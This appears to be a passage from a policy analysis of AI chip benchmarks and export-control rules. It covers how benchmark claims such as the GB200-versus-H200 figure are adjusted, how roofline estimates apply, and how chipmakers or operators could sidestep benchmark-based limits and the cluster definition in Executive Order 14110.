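A benchmark measures how fast a chip completes a specified task, so the result reflects arithmetic, memory, links and software. Patel and Singh write that standardized benchmarks such as MLPerf Inference exist because peak specifications do not predict delivered performance.

Results are hard to compare unless the task and the system are the same. Patel and Singh list a Groq system that generates text for each user about ten times as fast as an H100, but it uses 576 chips in about nine racks. Samsung's memory with built-in processing was about 1.6 times as fast as an A100, but only on the parts of a small language model that memory bandwidth limits. IBM's NorthPole chip was up to five times as energy-efficient as an H100 at recognizing images, but that is little evidence of how fast it would run language models.

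Even a comparison between two chips from the same company can vary enormously. Nvidia advertised its GB200 as 30 times as fast as the H200 at running models. IFP found that this result came from a large mixture-of-experts model that had to respond very quickly to each user, which suits the GB200's 72-chip NVLink groups. It also compared 4-bit arithmetic on the GB200 with 8-bit arithmetic on the H200. IFP adjusted the figure step by step:

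| Adjustment | Divide by | Remaining GB200 advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's claim | | 30 |
| 8-bit arithmetic on both chips | 2 | 15 |
| H200s in larger NVLink groups | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Speed per dollar instead of per chip | 2.5 | 1.7 |

If users accept slower responses, the networking adjustment is 6 instead of 3.5, and the advantage per dollar disappears. Experts told IFP that the GB200 would have an advantage of 2.5 to 5 times per dollar over H200s in ordinary eight-chip groups for large mixture-of-experts models at typical commercial speeds.

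The price adjustment of 2.5 may be too large. In IFP's own data, B200 and B300 servers rent for 1.6 to 1.8 times as much as H200 servers, and using those ratios would leave an advantage of 2.3 to 2.7 times. GB200 systems could cost more than either, but the example shows that choosing the better chip to buy requires prices as well as benchmark results for a given task.

Outsiders need access to the hardware, a tuned program and a full description of the system to reproduce a benchmark. For unusual chips, they may also lack specifications that would help explain the result. *DABench-LLM* (2026), a benchmark for AI chips that are not GPUs, measures how evenly a chip spreads the work and how much of its arithmetic and memory it uses. It applies the roofline model only to the chips' main memory because the bandwidth of their faster shared memory is not public. Its estimate of operations per byte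 in training is:

operations per byte = 6 × parameters × tokens in the batch ÷ (4 × parameters + activation memory)

If activations take up little memory, this is about 1.5 operations per byte for each token in the batch. A batch of 2,048 tokens would give about 3,000 operations per byte, far above the H100's break-even point of 295. A benchmark with large training batches would therefore be a poor measure of a chip's memory bandwidth, and one that generates a single answer at a time would be a poor measure of its peak arithmetic speed.

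A chipmaker could get a low score on a regulatory benchmark by supplying slow software and releasing a faster version after the sale. Scores measured in good faith also become outdated as software improves. Huawei's developers, for example, raised utilization by more than a third on the same type of chip through software alone. A regulator could ask an independent laboratory to write its own program, but the laboratory might miss optimizations that a determined buyer would find.

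Changing system settings is another way to get around a benchmark. In 2023, Nvidia said its NVLink switches could connect 256 Hopper chips, but it now advertises groups of eight. IFP speculates that Nvidia disabled the larger groups in firmware and that Chinese engineers might be able to restore them. In 2020, Google joined two eight-chip systems to connect 16 A100s by NVLink. A benchmark run on a standard eight-chip server would not detect that chips had been connected in larger groups.

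### Rules that name several attributes

The legal effect of adding a second attribute depends on how the rule combines it with the first. Under the October 2022 rule, Nvidia could comply by reducing just one of the two attributes. Under the newer limits that the Bureau of Industry and Security set for case-by-case license reviews (BIS, 2026), a designer who exceeds both the TPP limit and the memory-bandwidth limit has to reduce both attributes.

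A rule that sets a separate limit for each attribute it covers doesn't need weights, but it treats all chips below the limits alike. A designer can bring every covered attribute close to its limit and improve whatever the rule leaves uncapped, such as memory capacity or, in the 2026 rule, interconnect bandwidth.

Designers can also move data to a kind of memory that the rule doesn't count. According to JD Supra, the 2026 measure is total bandwidth between a chip and dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the category that includes HBM. Groq's chips instead use static random access memory (SRAM) on the processor. A chip that kept all its weights in SRAM could generate text very quickly with no DRAM bandwidth. It would still have to meet the TPP limit, and buyers would need many such chips to hold a large model.

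The effect of a rule with two attributes also has to be measured in two ways. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change in policy could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. These figures match the results of dividing a TPP of about 56,000, close to the B300's, by the TPPs of the H20 and H200, respectively. The B300 has only 2 times the memory bandwidth of the H20 and 1.7 times that of the H200. Moving from the H20 to the H200 therefore greatly narrows the arithmetic gap but hardly changes the gap in memory bandwidth.

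President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023 and revoked in January 2025, defined a reportable computing cluster as machines in one datacenter, connected by networking of more than 100 gigabits per second, with a combined theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes this definition as one of the order's two main compute triggers, alongside a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for training a model.

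Network speed determined which machines counted as part of the same cluster, but a faster network didn't raise the cluster's score. The test was therefore fairly easy to apply from a list of equipment. Outsiders would have needed to know the number and type of chips, the network layout and the location of the machines, and companies often keep this information private.

The order did not specify a precision for the operations. About 101,000 H100s would reach 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, but only 51,000 at 8 bits. Reaching the same total with H20s at 8 bits would take about 338,000 chips, with eight times the combined memory bandwidth of the 51,000 H100s. An operator could therefore have built a very large system for generating text, including the answers used in reinforcement learning, without reaching the threshold.

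Operators could have avoided the network condition too. The A800 cluster that Wang and colleagues used had exactly 100 gigabits per second of network bandwidth per chip, so a larger cluster with the same links might not have met the definition. An operator could also have split its machines between buildings. Methods such as DiLoCo let developers train across sites with much slower connections, so a rule of this kind could miss machines training the same model.

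*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an international system with thresholds for arithmetic, memory bandwidth and interconnect speed, plus quotas for each buyer and regular updates. Updates would help because a fixed bandwidth limit becomes more restrictive as arithmetic gets faster. Quotas would help because buyers can make up for a low limit on each chip by ordering more chips. But the quotas would need a unit, and the choice of unit affects how much of a quota each chip uses. Measured by TPP, one H100 uses as much as 6.7 H20s, but measured by memory bandwidth, it uses less than one H20.
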